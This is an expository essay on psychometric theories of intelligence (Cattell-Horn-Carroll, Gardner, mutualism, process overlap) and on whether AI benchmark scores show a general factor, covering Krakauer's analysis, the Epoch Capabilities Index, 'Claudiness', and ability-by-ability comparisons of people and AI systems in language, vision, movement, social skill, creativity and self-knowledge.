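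Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid and crystallized intelligence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) defines fluid intelligence as reasoning in new situations with little help from acquired knowledge. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill gained through learning and experience. Cattell thought that people use fluid intelligence to build crystallized intelligence, because someone who reasons well learns more from the same lessons.

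Mental abilities change differently with age, which is a good reason to distinguish fluid reasoning from knowledge. Jolakoski and colleagues report that processing speed peaks at about 18 or 19. Fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier than knowledge, which stays fairly stable for much longer. A 70-year-old may therefore be worse at unfamiliar puzzles than she was at 25 but know more words, and a single number can't describe both changes.

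In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test scores, which he arranged on three levels. The general factor is at the top, a handful of broad abilities are below it, and dozens of narrow ones, such as spelling or memory for digits, are at the bottom. Other psychologists soon merged his scheme with the one that Cattell had developed with John Horn. The result is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. According to Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, nearly all major IQ tests now follow it in their design and interpretation, and Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it for their test of AI. Its main broad abilities are:

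- reasoning about unfamiliar problems (fluid intelligence)
- vocabulary and general knowledge (crystallized intelligence)
- working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it
- storing new information for the long term
- bringing stored words and ideas to mind fluently
- visual processing, such as imagining how an object looks from behind
- auditory processing, such as telling similar speech sounds apart
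- speed on simple tasks
- mathematical knowledge
- reading and writing

Longer versions of the list add reaction speed, specialist knowledge, and abilities that involve touch, smell or movement.

CHC theory is a compromise, and parts of it are still in dispute. Horn never accepted the general factor at the top. In some studies, that factor is almost indistinguishable from fluid intelligence, so it is unclear what the separate label adds. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) compared several schemes using the scores of 436 adults on 42 tests. They preferred an older division between verbal and perceptual abilities, which fit the scores better than the division into fluid and crystallized intelligence, and added a separate ability to rotate images in the mind. But they also cite work in which the general factors from three different sets of tests correlated perfectly, which is good evidence that the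 general factor does not depend on one psychologist's choice of tests.

*Evaluation of multidimensional models of WAIS-IV subtest performance* challenges the idea of a single general factor. A model with four independent general factors fitted scores from the WAIS-IV, a widely used IQ test for adults, better than a model with one. One of the four factors was much stronger than the others, but simulations suggested that the statistical method might have produced this imbalance. A model with more factors also has more freedom to match any data, so the better fit is not decisive.

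These disputes are mostly about how many factors to use and what to call them. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (Lubinski, 2004) describes a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with the general factor at the top. It adds that measuring specific abilities as well improves long-term predictions of how people's lives turn out. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* (Coyle, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion from Coyle's research on mathematical and verbal abilities. Two people with the same overall score but opposite strengths will tend to do well at different things.

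### Gardner's multiple intelligences

The Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner proposed the most popular theory of many intelligences in *Frames of Mind* (1983), and he did not start from correlations. He listed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic (controlling one's body and handling objects), interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). Mueller and Massaron's guide to AI lists nearly the same seven, with creativity in place of music.

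Gardner and Moran (2006), in *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, define an intelligence as a potential to process information in ways that help people solve problems or make things that their culture values. Gardner used eight criteria to decide what qualified. He asked whether brain damage could destroy or spare the ability on its own, and whether savants or prodigies had it to an exceptional degree. He looked for a core set of mental operations, a path of development from novice to expert, and a plausible evolutionary history. He also looked for a system of symbols for expressing the ability, such as musical notation, and for support from laboratory experiments and test scores. He later added an eighth intelligence, the naturalistic, which is the ability to recognise and sort the things around us. He considered a ninth, existential intelligence, but in 2006 he was not yet convinced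 it met the criteria.

Gardner calls the intelligences "relatively independent", and his theory depends on this. Waterhouse (2023), in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*, quotes an earlier paper in which Gardner and a colleague admitted that significant correlations between the intelligences on appropriate tests would invalidate their supposed independence.

The psychologists Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon published a direct test of Gardner's eight intelligences in 2006. Visser's thesis *Beyond g* reports that 200 people took two tests for each intelligence, plus a separate test of general ability. Every test of a purely cognitive ability correlated significantly with the general one. The tests also correlated positively with each other, and factor analysis showed a large general factor. One of the two tests most closely tied to that factor was a classification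 task meant to measure naturalistic intelligence, which Gardner counts as separate from logic. But the musical and bodily-kinesthetic tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not correlate significantly with general ability.

Gardner objected that most of the tests relied on language and logic, so they were bound to correlate. Visser, Ashton and Vernon replied that a test which uses language does not necessarily measure differences in language ability. If everyone understands the instructions for a spatial puzzle equally well, the instructions cannot explain why some people solve it and others don't. They had also included nonverbal tests for most of the intelligences. Their reply seems sound for tests with simple instructions, but it would fail for any test whose wording some people struggle to understand.

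Other studies have had mixed results. Waterhouse mentions one that found independent linguistic, logical-mathematical and spatial scales. In another, 294 children took tasks based on Gardner's theory as well as a conventional set of aptitude tests. The scores on Gardner's tasks formed one factor and the aptitude scores formed another, with no general factor across both. This fits poorly with Gardner's theory, because scores for his different intelligences were correlated, and also with the view that one general factor runs through every test. Such results are difficult to compare because nobody has produced standard tests of Gardner's intelligences. One questionnaire that 1,000 schools used gave inconsistent measurements.

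Gardner and Moran say that conventional tests are unsuitable. They want each intelligence assessed in its natural setting, for example bodily-kinesthetic intelligence through movement, and they report that such assessments revealed distinctive profiles in children as young as three or four. But uneven profiles are common even when abilities correlate at 0.5, so they do not show that the intelligences are independent. Gardner and Moran also suggest that correlations between the intelligences could reflect the way they interact. But no set of scores could count against the theory if low correlations are taken as independence and high ones as interaction. Gardner does grant, in a passage quoted in RIOT IQ's *Are there multiple intelligences in the human mind*, that almost every test of ability correlates at least a little with the others.

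Gardner wrote that each intelligence has dedicated neural networks. Waterhouse's main complaint is that no researcher has found them, and that neuroscientists now think brain networks serve many functions at once. *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* (2018) defends Gardner by matching more than 500 studies of brain function to the eight intelligences. But activity in a brain region while someone listens to music does not show that the region serves only music.

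Overall, the evidence is against eight independent intelligences, although musical and bodily skill may be fairly separate from the rest. Robert Sternberg's 1985 theory divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical kinds. Researchers also dispute whether practical intelligence is more than general ability combined with experience.

### Why abilities might correlate

Spearman explained the positive manifold by proposing that every test draws on the same underlying ability. At least three other explanations can account for the four-test example above without any central ability.

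Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, published the oldest of them in 1916. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent processes, and each test draws equally on a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250 processes, half of what each one uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. The first eigenvalue is again about 2.5. With 20 such tests, probably no process would be common to all of them, yet the general factor would look just as convincing.

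Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more complicated explanations and so gets more practice at reasoning, and a child who reasons well can work out the meaning of new words. In a simplified version of their model, each ability ends up at the level

$$x_i = K_i + m \sum_{j \neq i} x_j$$

where $K_i$ is the level it would reach alone and $m$ is the strength of the help it gets from each of the others. Suppose there are four abilities, and their $K_i$ vary equally and independently from person to person. If $m$ is about 0.16, the final abilities correlate at 0.5. The correlations come entirely from development, which makes Cattell's idea of investment a special case of this mechanism. Van der Maas and colleagues called it mutualism.

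Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, resembles Thomson's model but gives some processes a special role. Most tests, whatever their subject, require people to control their attention and keep intermediate results in mind. Someone who is weak at this can get an answer wrong even with all the specific skills it requires. Suppose a person keeps track of the steps of a spatial puzzle 70% of the time and can handle the spatial part 90% of the time. If these are independent, the person solves $0.7 \times 0.9 = 63\%$ of such puzzles, and perfect spatial skill would only raise this to 70%. The theory also explains why tests of fluid reasoning tend to have the highest loadings on the general factor, since they rely most on these processes.

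Correlations alone cannot show which explanation is right, and several may be partly true. The general factor is a real pattern in people's scores, but psychologists do not know whether a single thing in the mind causes it.

### From people to machines

Human intelligence therefore has many dimensions, and this conclusion does not depend on Gardner. It is also compatible with a general factor. CHC theory includes both, as does the four-test example, in which one component accounts for 62.5% of the variance and the other three account for the rest. Having many dimensions does not show that people cannot be compared overall, because their scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together (the positive manifold). Using the general factor to place humans and machines on one scale is still problematic, because its weights come from differences among people.

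We can't infer from those differences which abilities must go together in a machine. People who can repeat long strings of digits tend to reason better than people who can't, but storing millions of digits doesn't enable a telephone to reason, and a simple calculator does arithmetic without understanding language. The explanations of the positive manifold all rely on facts about people, such as shared brain processes or how children develop, and these may not apply to a machine with a different design and history. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) similarly argue that IQ tests at best track a broader capacity "in one species".

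Inferring that a machine's abilities must be unrelated would be just as wrong. Musical skill did not correlate significantly with general ability among Visser's 200 participants, but one method of training might give a machine both musical and language skills. Some tasks also require intermediate results, whether a person or a machine performs them, so a machine that kept losing track of its work would fail at many different tasks, much as process overlap theory describes for people. Researchers have to analyse AI systems' own scores to find out whether their abilities correlate.

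## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

Researchers can apply Spearman's method to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then look for factors that would explain why the columns correlate. The table usually has large gaps, because developers don't publish every score and rarely run new models on old benchmarks.

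Most of these studies have found one large factor, but an early exception by Ryan Burnell and other researchers in 2023 settled on three, including one they called comprehension. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's 2024 analysis of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. For human test scores, the first component typically accounts for 40–60%. Ilić and Gignac compared their factor to crystallized intelligence rather than treating it as a sign of general intelligence, and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a general factor, among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

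Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between the rankings was 0.79 when both benchmarks came from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 when they came from different categories. If models' abilities in different categories were unrelated, the second figure should be near zero.

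Krakauer's own table covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For 19 of them, he had scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science questions). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores. It would account for the same share if every pair of benchmarks correlated at about 0.88, far higher than the correlations between most human mental tests.

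### Newer and larger models

Anyone who tests children aged 6 to 16 together will find that shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release date can have the same effect on models. According to Krakauer, it accounts for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores. Suppose the two benchmarks had nothing else in common. Their correlation would still be the product of their correlations with the date:

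$$\sqrt{0.47} \times \sqrt{0.72} \approx 0.58$$

This is Spearman's formula for a single shared factor, with the calendar in place of general intelligence.

Epoch AI gives the same warning about its rankings. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. All ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. Some of that correlation may still be due to progress over time, since a straight line can't fully remove a trend that speeds up or slows down.

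A model's size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed models' scores on 19 language and logic tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns then built a statistical model that treats size as a cause of ability and also rescales the scores, so that an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. This analysis found two factors of similar weight, with 41% and 36%, instead of one dominant factor.

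Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mainly a stand-in for size. But a version with the rescaling and without size produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the rescaling seems to have produced the split. The number of large factors a study finds can therefore depend on how the scores are scaled.

Whether to control for a model's date and size depends on the question. The correlation between children's shoe size and vocabulary doesn't show that big feet help them learn words, but we can still safely predict that a child will have bigger feet and know more words in two years. Similarly, if larger training runs raise many abilities at once, those abilities will keep rising together as long as the runs keep growing, whether or not the models have anything like a central ability.

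That prediction covers only the abilities that the training improves, and factor analysis doesn't help identify the others. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything, and researchers would normally leave the test out. AI systems could therefore show a large general factor and still have only some of the dimensions of intelligence, as step 3 of the argument claims, because the missing dimensions would not show up in that factor.

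### What fell in Krakauer's study

The fall in Krakauer's title refers to the general factor's share of the variance, which fell while the models kept improving. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. He attributes the change to specialisation. In the first period, the leading companies all built bigger networks and trained them on more text. Later they began to train some models especially for code, give models tools, and have them reason at length before answering.

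This may be right, but the evidence is thin. Krakauer calls results from samples as small as seven models provisional. The general trend probably inflated the 92% more than the 77%, because the first period lasted thirteen months and the second only six, though Krakauer argues that models from one period are too close in time for the trend to matter. The models' average score also rose from 59% to 80%, and they may have become more alike as they approached full marks. Correlations shrink when test-takers are alike, which is how Spearman explained the low correlations among university students. For the period from September 2024, Krakauer gives a share of 64%, based on four models and four benchmarks. In every analysis with enough data for a test, the second factor was no larger than chance could produce.

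Krakauer also looked at what remained after he removed the general factor. Most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he interprets them as trade-offs, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the calculation itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so once it is gone, each model's five remainders add up to nearly zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. If the remainders vary equally, the average correlation between $n$ benchmarks must be

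$$\bar{r} = -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

which is −0.25 for five. Krakauer's average is almost exactly what the arithmetic requires, so it says nothing about trade-offs. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative, because nothing forces them to. Competition mathematics went with doctoral science (0.59) and school arithmetic with short programs (0.53), which may be a sign of two narrower abilities below the general one.

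### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the correlations between benchmarks to place models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, even if they have never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that the score of a model $m$ on a benchmark $b$ follows the equation

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

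where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose that $\alpha_b$ is 1 for two benchmarks, and an old model scores 50% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. By the equation, the hard benchmark is two points more difficult, since $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$. A new model was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50%. It must therefore be two points more capable than the old model, and it should score about 88% on the easy benchmark. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best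 fitted them.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index uses a different scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities and that they chose it for simplicity. It still works fairly well, and for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted equation explains 81% of the variance on average. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software engineering test and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

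### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns with a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. That share is much lower than Krakauer's 90%, probably in part because the benchmarks were more varied and all dated from 2023 or later. A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at long computer tasks, such as operating ordinary software, but comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". GPT-5 was among the five lowest.

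Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor in AI benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores still rise together. Both worlds would produce nearly the same benchmark scores.

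Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model works through programming tasks on its own, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI also suggests that companies' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if one general ability improved everything. A better test would be to measure models on an unusual skill and see whether the scores follow the general factor. However, outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure that a skill is unusual for a given model.

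If the world is deep, AI might gain the abilities it lacks as by-products of general progress. If it is contingent, someone has to pay to develop each one, and an ability that is hard to train or that few customers want could stay missing for a long time. Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to what developers can add this way. So neither case supports step 4, the claim that the missing abilities are permanently out of reach, though the contingent case gives a reason to expect AI's abilities to remain uneven.

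### Adding people to the scale

A factor that ranks models against each other may not work for comparing models with people. In the equation behind the index, a test-taker with a higher $C$ gets a higher score on every benchmark. The scores of people and models don't fit this pattern. On GPQA Diamond, people who have a doctorate (or are working towards one) in a field other than the question's get about 22%, slightly less than they would by guessing, while the best models get more than 90%. On tests with abstract or visual puzzles, ordinary people do very well and many models have done badly. The models would need a higher $C$ than the people to explain the first result and a lower $C$ to explain the second, so no single number can fit both.

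In September 2026 a group of researchers therefore extended the index to four axes. Each test-taker has four ability levels, and each benchmark has four weights that determine how much each ability counts towards the score. The test-takers included AI models and nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that a model carries out on its own), and "legacy" question answering (mainly older benchmarks). The four-axis version was much better than a single axis at predicting scores that the researchers had held back.

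The best models ranked above every human group on the scientific axis, close to skilled non-specialists on the agentic axis, and probably above average people but below experts in fluid intelligence. The legacy axis provides little information about current models because nobody has run the newest ones on the benchmarks that define it.

These positions are uncertain. Only 6% of the table was filled in, and without further assumptions the calculation did not produce a single set of axes. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled non-specialists on every axis, and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below average people in fluid intelligence. The scores clearly show that one axis is not enough to describe both people and models,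 but the choice of four is much less certain.

A test may also measure different things in people and in models. Haznitrama and colleagues gave both a task that involves finding tokens hidden in boxes without opening the same box needlessly. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words that contained no new information. The main difficulty was remembering for the people and working with the images for the models. On a set of pattern puzzles, the version with figures was easier for people than the one with letters and symbols, but tended to be harder for the models.

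This is a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns lists other reasons to doubt that benchmarks do. Models may have seen the answers in training, some official answers are wrong, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can noticeably change a model's score. Using many benchmarks helps much less if they share a fault, as with the jury in the earlier example.

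### Is there a unit of capability?

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI has a true unit. This is a separate problem, and it would remain even if every benchmark measured the right thing. A degree Celsius is a true unit because it is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. By contrast, if one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not necessarily 50% better, because the scores don't measure the size of the difference.

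The index does not solve this, according to Lewis, because the distances between models depend on the S-shaped curve that its makers chose. A curve made of straight lines fits the data about equally well but would give somewhat different distances. Changing the curve hardly affects the overall picture, so Lewis is more concerned about the benchmarks. People design them to tell current models apart, so the benchmarks change as the models do. Progress appeared to speed up in 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning came out at about the same time and may have exaggerated those models' gains, though Lewis admits that the evidence is far from conclusive.

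The choice of scale can make the same progress look steady or explosive. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model succeeds at it half of the time. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability $C$ predicts its time horizon fairly well through the formula

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The best models gain an estimated 0.55 points a year on the index. The index rises in a straight line, but each 0.55-point gain multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. Lewis thinks it would be absurd to treat the time horizon as an amount of capability. It rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6, so on that reading this one update would count as more progress than all of AI's history before it.

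Some of Lewis's readers were less pessimistic. One pointed out that the choice of a temperature scale isn't obvious either, and that scientists deal with this by checking whether a measure predicts the outcomes they care about. This reader would replace questions about general capability with narrower ones, such as whether a model can solve a problem that takes a skilled person a week. Another wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees with Lewis. Ho and colleagues say their own scores are useful for many purposes even without an intuitive meaning. Lewis suggests that economic measures such as revenue are the least bad, because people care about money directly.

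The lack of a unit gives only limited support to the claim that AI can't surpass human intelligence. "Twice as intelligent as a person" and "halfway to human level" both need a unit, but "better than a person at mathematics" needs only an order, which Lewis accepts that good tests can usually establish. Dominance doesn't need a unit either, because it compares the machine and the person on one dimension at a time. The lack of a unit becomes a problem when somebody adds up the scores in a jagged profile. The earlier example put a machine with 160 points ahead of a person with 100 by assuming that a point of memory is worth as much as a point of reasoning, which nothing in the benchmark data can establish.

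## Which human abilities do today's systems have, and which do they lack?

Comparing people and machines one ability at a time avoids having to decide how much each ability should count. In *The 7 Kinds of Intelligence*, Mueller and Massaron made such a comparison in a table that rated the potential of machines to simulate seven human abilities. The article is dated 11 June 2018, the day OpenAI announced its first GPT model, so they could hardly have taken modern language models into account. Their ratings are therefore predictions that can be checked against what machines have done since.

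| Ability | Machines' potential | Reason given in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical-mathematical | High | Computers already excel at calculating and comparing |
| Visual-spatial | Moderate | Self-driving cars and robot vacuums have trouble with their surroundings |
| Bodily-kinesthetic | Moderate | Robots are precise at repetitive work but sometimes lack grace |
| Interpersonal | Low to moderate | Computers match keywords without understanding the question |
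| Linguistic | Low | Computers can often barely pick keywords out of speech |
| Creative | None | Computers only recombine existing patterns |
| Intrapersonal | None | Computers have no desires and no awareness of what they do |

The gap between people and machines on an ability can be closed, closing or unknown. It is closed if the best systems do at least as well as ordinary people on a sound test of the ability, and closing if they do worse but are catching up. For some abilities the gap is unknown because nobody has a good enough test.

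### Logic and language

The high rating for logic and mathematics was right. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote to be extremely hard for AI. That score is self-reported, but computers have verified many of the new proofs that OpenAI's unreleased model produced.

The low rating for language was the table's clearest mistake. In Hendrycks and colleagues' test, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing, which included finding typos and answering questions about long documents. It also got full marks for transcribing speech, but none for hearing the separate sounds within words, for example to judge whether the made-up words "tref" and "gref" rhyme.

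Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of Turing's typed-conversation test in 2025. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular character, but only 36% of the time when they didn't, which suggests that style matters a great deal in this test. Five minutes of small talk is not a demanding standard, but judges chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that works by matching keywords, only 23% of the time.

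### Sight

Mueller and Massaron gave self-driving cars as an example of how hard it is to simulate spatial ability. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with the crash rates of human drivers in the same areas. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This shows that a machine can handle a difficult spatial task more safely than most people, but not that the taxis could cope anywhere, because they carry laser and radar sensors and drive only where Waymo has prepared detailed maps.

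General-purpose models are weaker at seeing. GPT-5 got 4 of the 10 points for visual processing in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, and none of those 4 were for visual reasoning. The reasoning tasks included spotting the same shape after a rotation and working out which flat pattern of squares could not fold into a cube.

BabyVision, a benchmark reported in January 2026, showed a similar weakness. It contains 388 visual puzzles that require almost no language or knowledge. Adults scored 94% on average, while the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 50%, which is lower than six-year-old children scored. One likely reason is that language models do much of their reasoning in words, and some things are hard to put into words, such as the exact path of one line through a tangle of others. This would also explain why GPT-5 did much better on a box-searching task when researchers described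 the images in words. Google has since released better models, so the gap may now be smaller.

### Movement and Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This is known as Moravec's paradox.

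Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are probably not very good at it. We notice the effort of long division but not of picking up a cup, so we misjudge which takes more computation.

Another reason is that practice data for physical tasks is scarce. Language models can learn from existing text, but nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel and do. A robot that needed a minute for each attempt at a task would take about 84 years to match the number of chess games that AlphaZero played in nine hours. Simulations are faster, but it is hard to simulate how cloth folds or a wet plate slips.

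The paradox is only a rough tendency. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, and people tend to remember the surprising cases. The paradox also doesn't set a permanent limit on machines, since evolution produced these skills without understanding them.

Robots have improved since 2018. Mueller and Massaron distinguished truly independent movement from that of a surgical device that a surgeon controls. In 2025 Ji Woong Kim and colleagues reported that a robot had carried out one stage of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the ducts and arteries, without human help. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders they tried, but these came from dead pigs, so the robot didn't have to deal with bleeding or breathing. It was also slower than a surgeon.

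Also in 2025, the company Physical Intelligence let robots practise folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the amount of work they finished in a given time and roughly halved their failures. Robots remain much worse at a wide variety of household jobs. In that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, which tested control of a simulated robot in 50 such jobs, the winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly finished jobs. The gap in movement is closing slowly, and "moderate" is still a reasonable description.

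### Dealing with other people

Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence in 2025. A typical question describes a man whose colleague is being praised for an idea he stole from him. Test-takers choose the most effective reaction from a list, and the right answer is to talk to his superior. The models got 81% of the answers right on average, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that originally validated the tests. GPT-4, one of the models, also wrote new questions. When the researchers gave the original and new tests to 467 people, the two sets were about equally difficult.

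That is far above the table's "low to moderate", but these tests measure whether someone knows the best response to a described situation. A person in a real argument also has to notice that something is wrong, often from a face or a tone of voice, and then respond well over many minutes.

AI models can also work out what someone knows and still fail to predict what that person will do. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and think. In one of their example questions, Mary takes a can of mouldy crisps to a supermarket cashier, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. In 2024, Yuling Gu and colleagues found that the models of the time usually answered such questions correctly but often failed to predict that someone like Mary would pay for the crisps.

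Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford found a larger difference between test results and real use. They wrote ten medical scenarios and asked 1,298 people in Britain what might be wrong and what they should do. Three language models, working alone, identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, no more often than people who used other sources of their choice. Users left out important details and didn't always pick out the right suggestion from the model's replies. Written exams don't test whether a doctor knows which questions to ask a patient who leaves things out, as a good doctor does.

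That study tested models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. AI systems have caught up with people on written tests of emotional knowledge, but there is no equally good measure of how well they deal with people over weeks or months.

### Creativity

*The 7 Kinds of Intelligence* rates machines' creative potential at zero on the grounds that a machine only combines existing patterns and that real creation requires self-awareness. If self-awareness is part of the definition of creativity, nothing a machine produces could count as evidence that it is creative, because tests can only show whether its products are original and good.

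The largest comparison, by Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, used scores from 100,000 people on a task that takes a few minutes. Test-takers name ten words that are as different from each other as possible, and a program calculates how far apart the words' meanings are. "Cat" and "dog" would score low, and "cat" and "algebra" much higher. Some models beat the average person, but the more creative half of the participants scored higher on average than every model, and the top tenth scored higher still.

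People's scores on the task correlate with other signs of creativity, but that may not be true of machines' scores. A program that chose nouns at random from a dictionary would probably score well, so this test too may measure different things in people and machines.

Today's models give answers that lack variety, a weakness that tests of single answers don't detect. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver. Any one of these answers might seem creative on its own, but a thousand people would presumably have produced more ideas.

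Research ideas offer a more realistic test, because people can try them out. Chenglei Si and colleagues had experts judge research proposals about language models, without telling them which ones a model had written. The experts rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human researchers' ideas. In a follow-up in 2025, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers then scored the finished projects. The scores of the model's ideas, which had sounded good as proposals, dropped much more than those of the human ideas, and the model's lead disappeared.

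"None" was therefore too low, especially since models have now produced proofs that nobody had found. On short tests of originality, they now match the average person. Nobody has yet found a good way to compare them with the most creative people, whose work may take years to judge.

### Self-knowledge

The table's other zero is for intrapersonal intelligence, which Mueller and Massaron describe as understanding one's own interests and setting goals based on them. Whether a machine feels or wants anything is as much a philosophical question as an experimental one. But it is easy to test whether a system can identify gaps in its own knowledge, which is one part of self-knowledge.

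A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large language models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Yet models also produce confident false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero out of four for avoiding them.

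Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers encourage this by the way they score tests. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs nothing, guessing is always at least as good as admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer costs a point, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected value of

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

which is positive only if $p$ is more than one half. A system that aims for a high score should then decline to answer whenever it is less than 50% sure.

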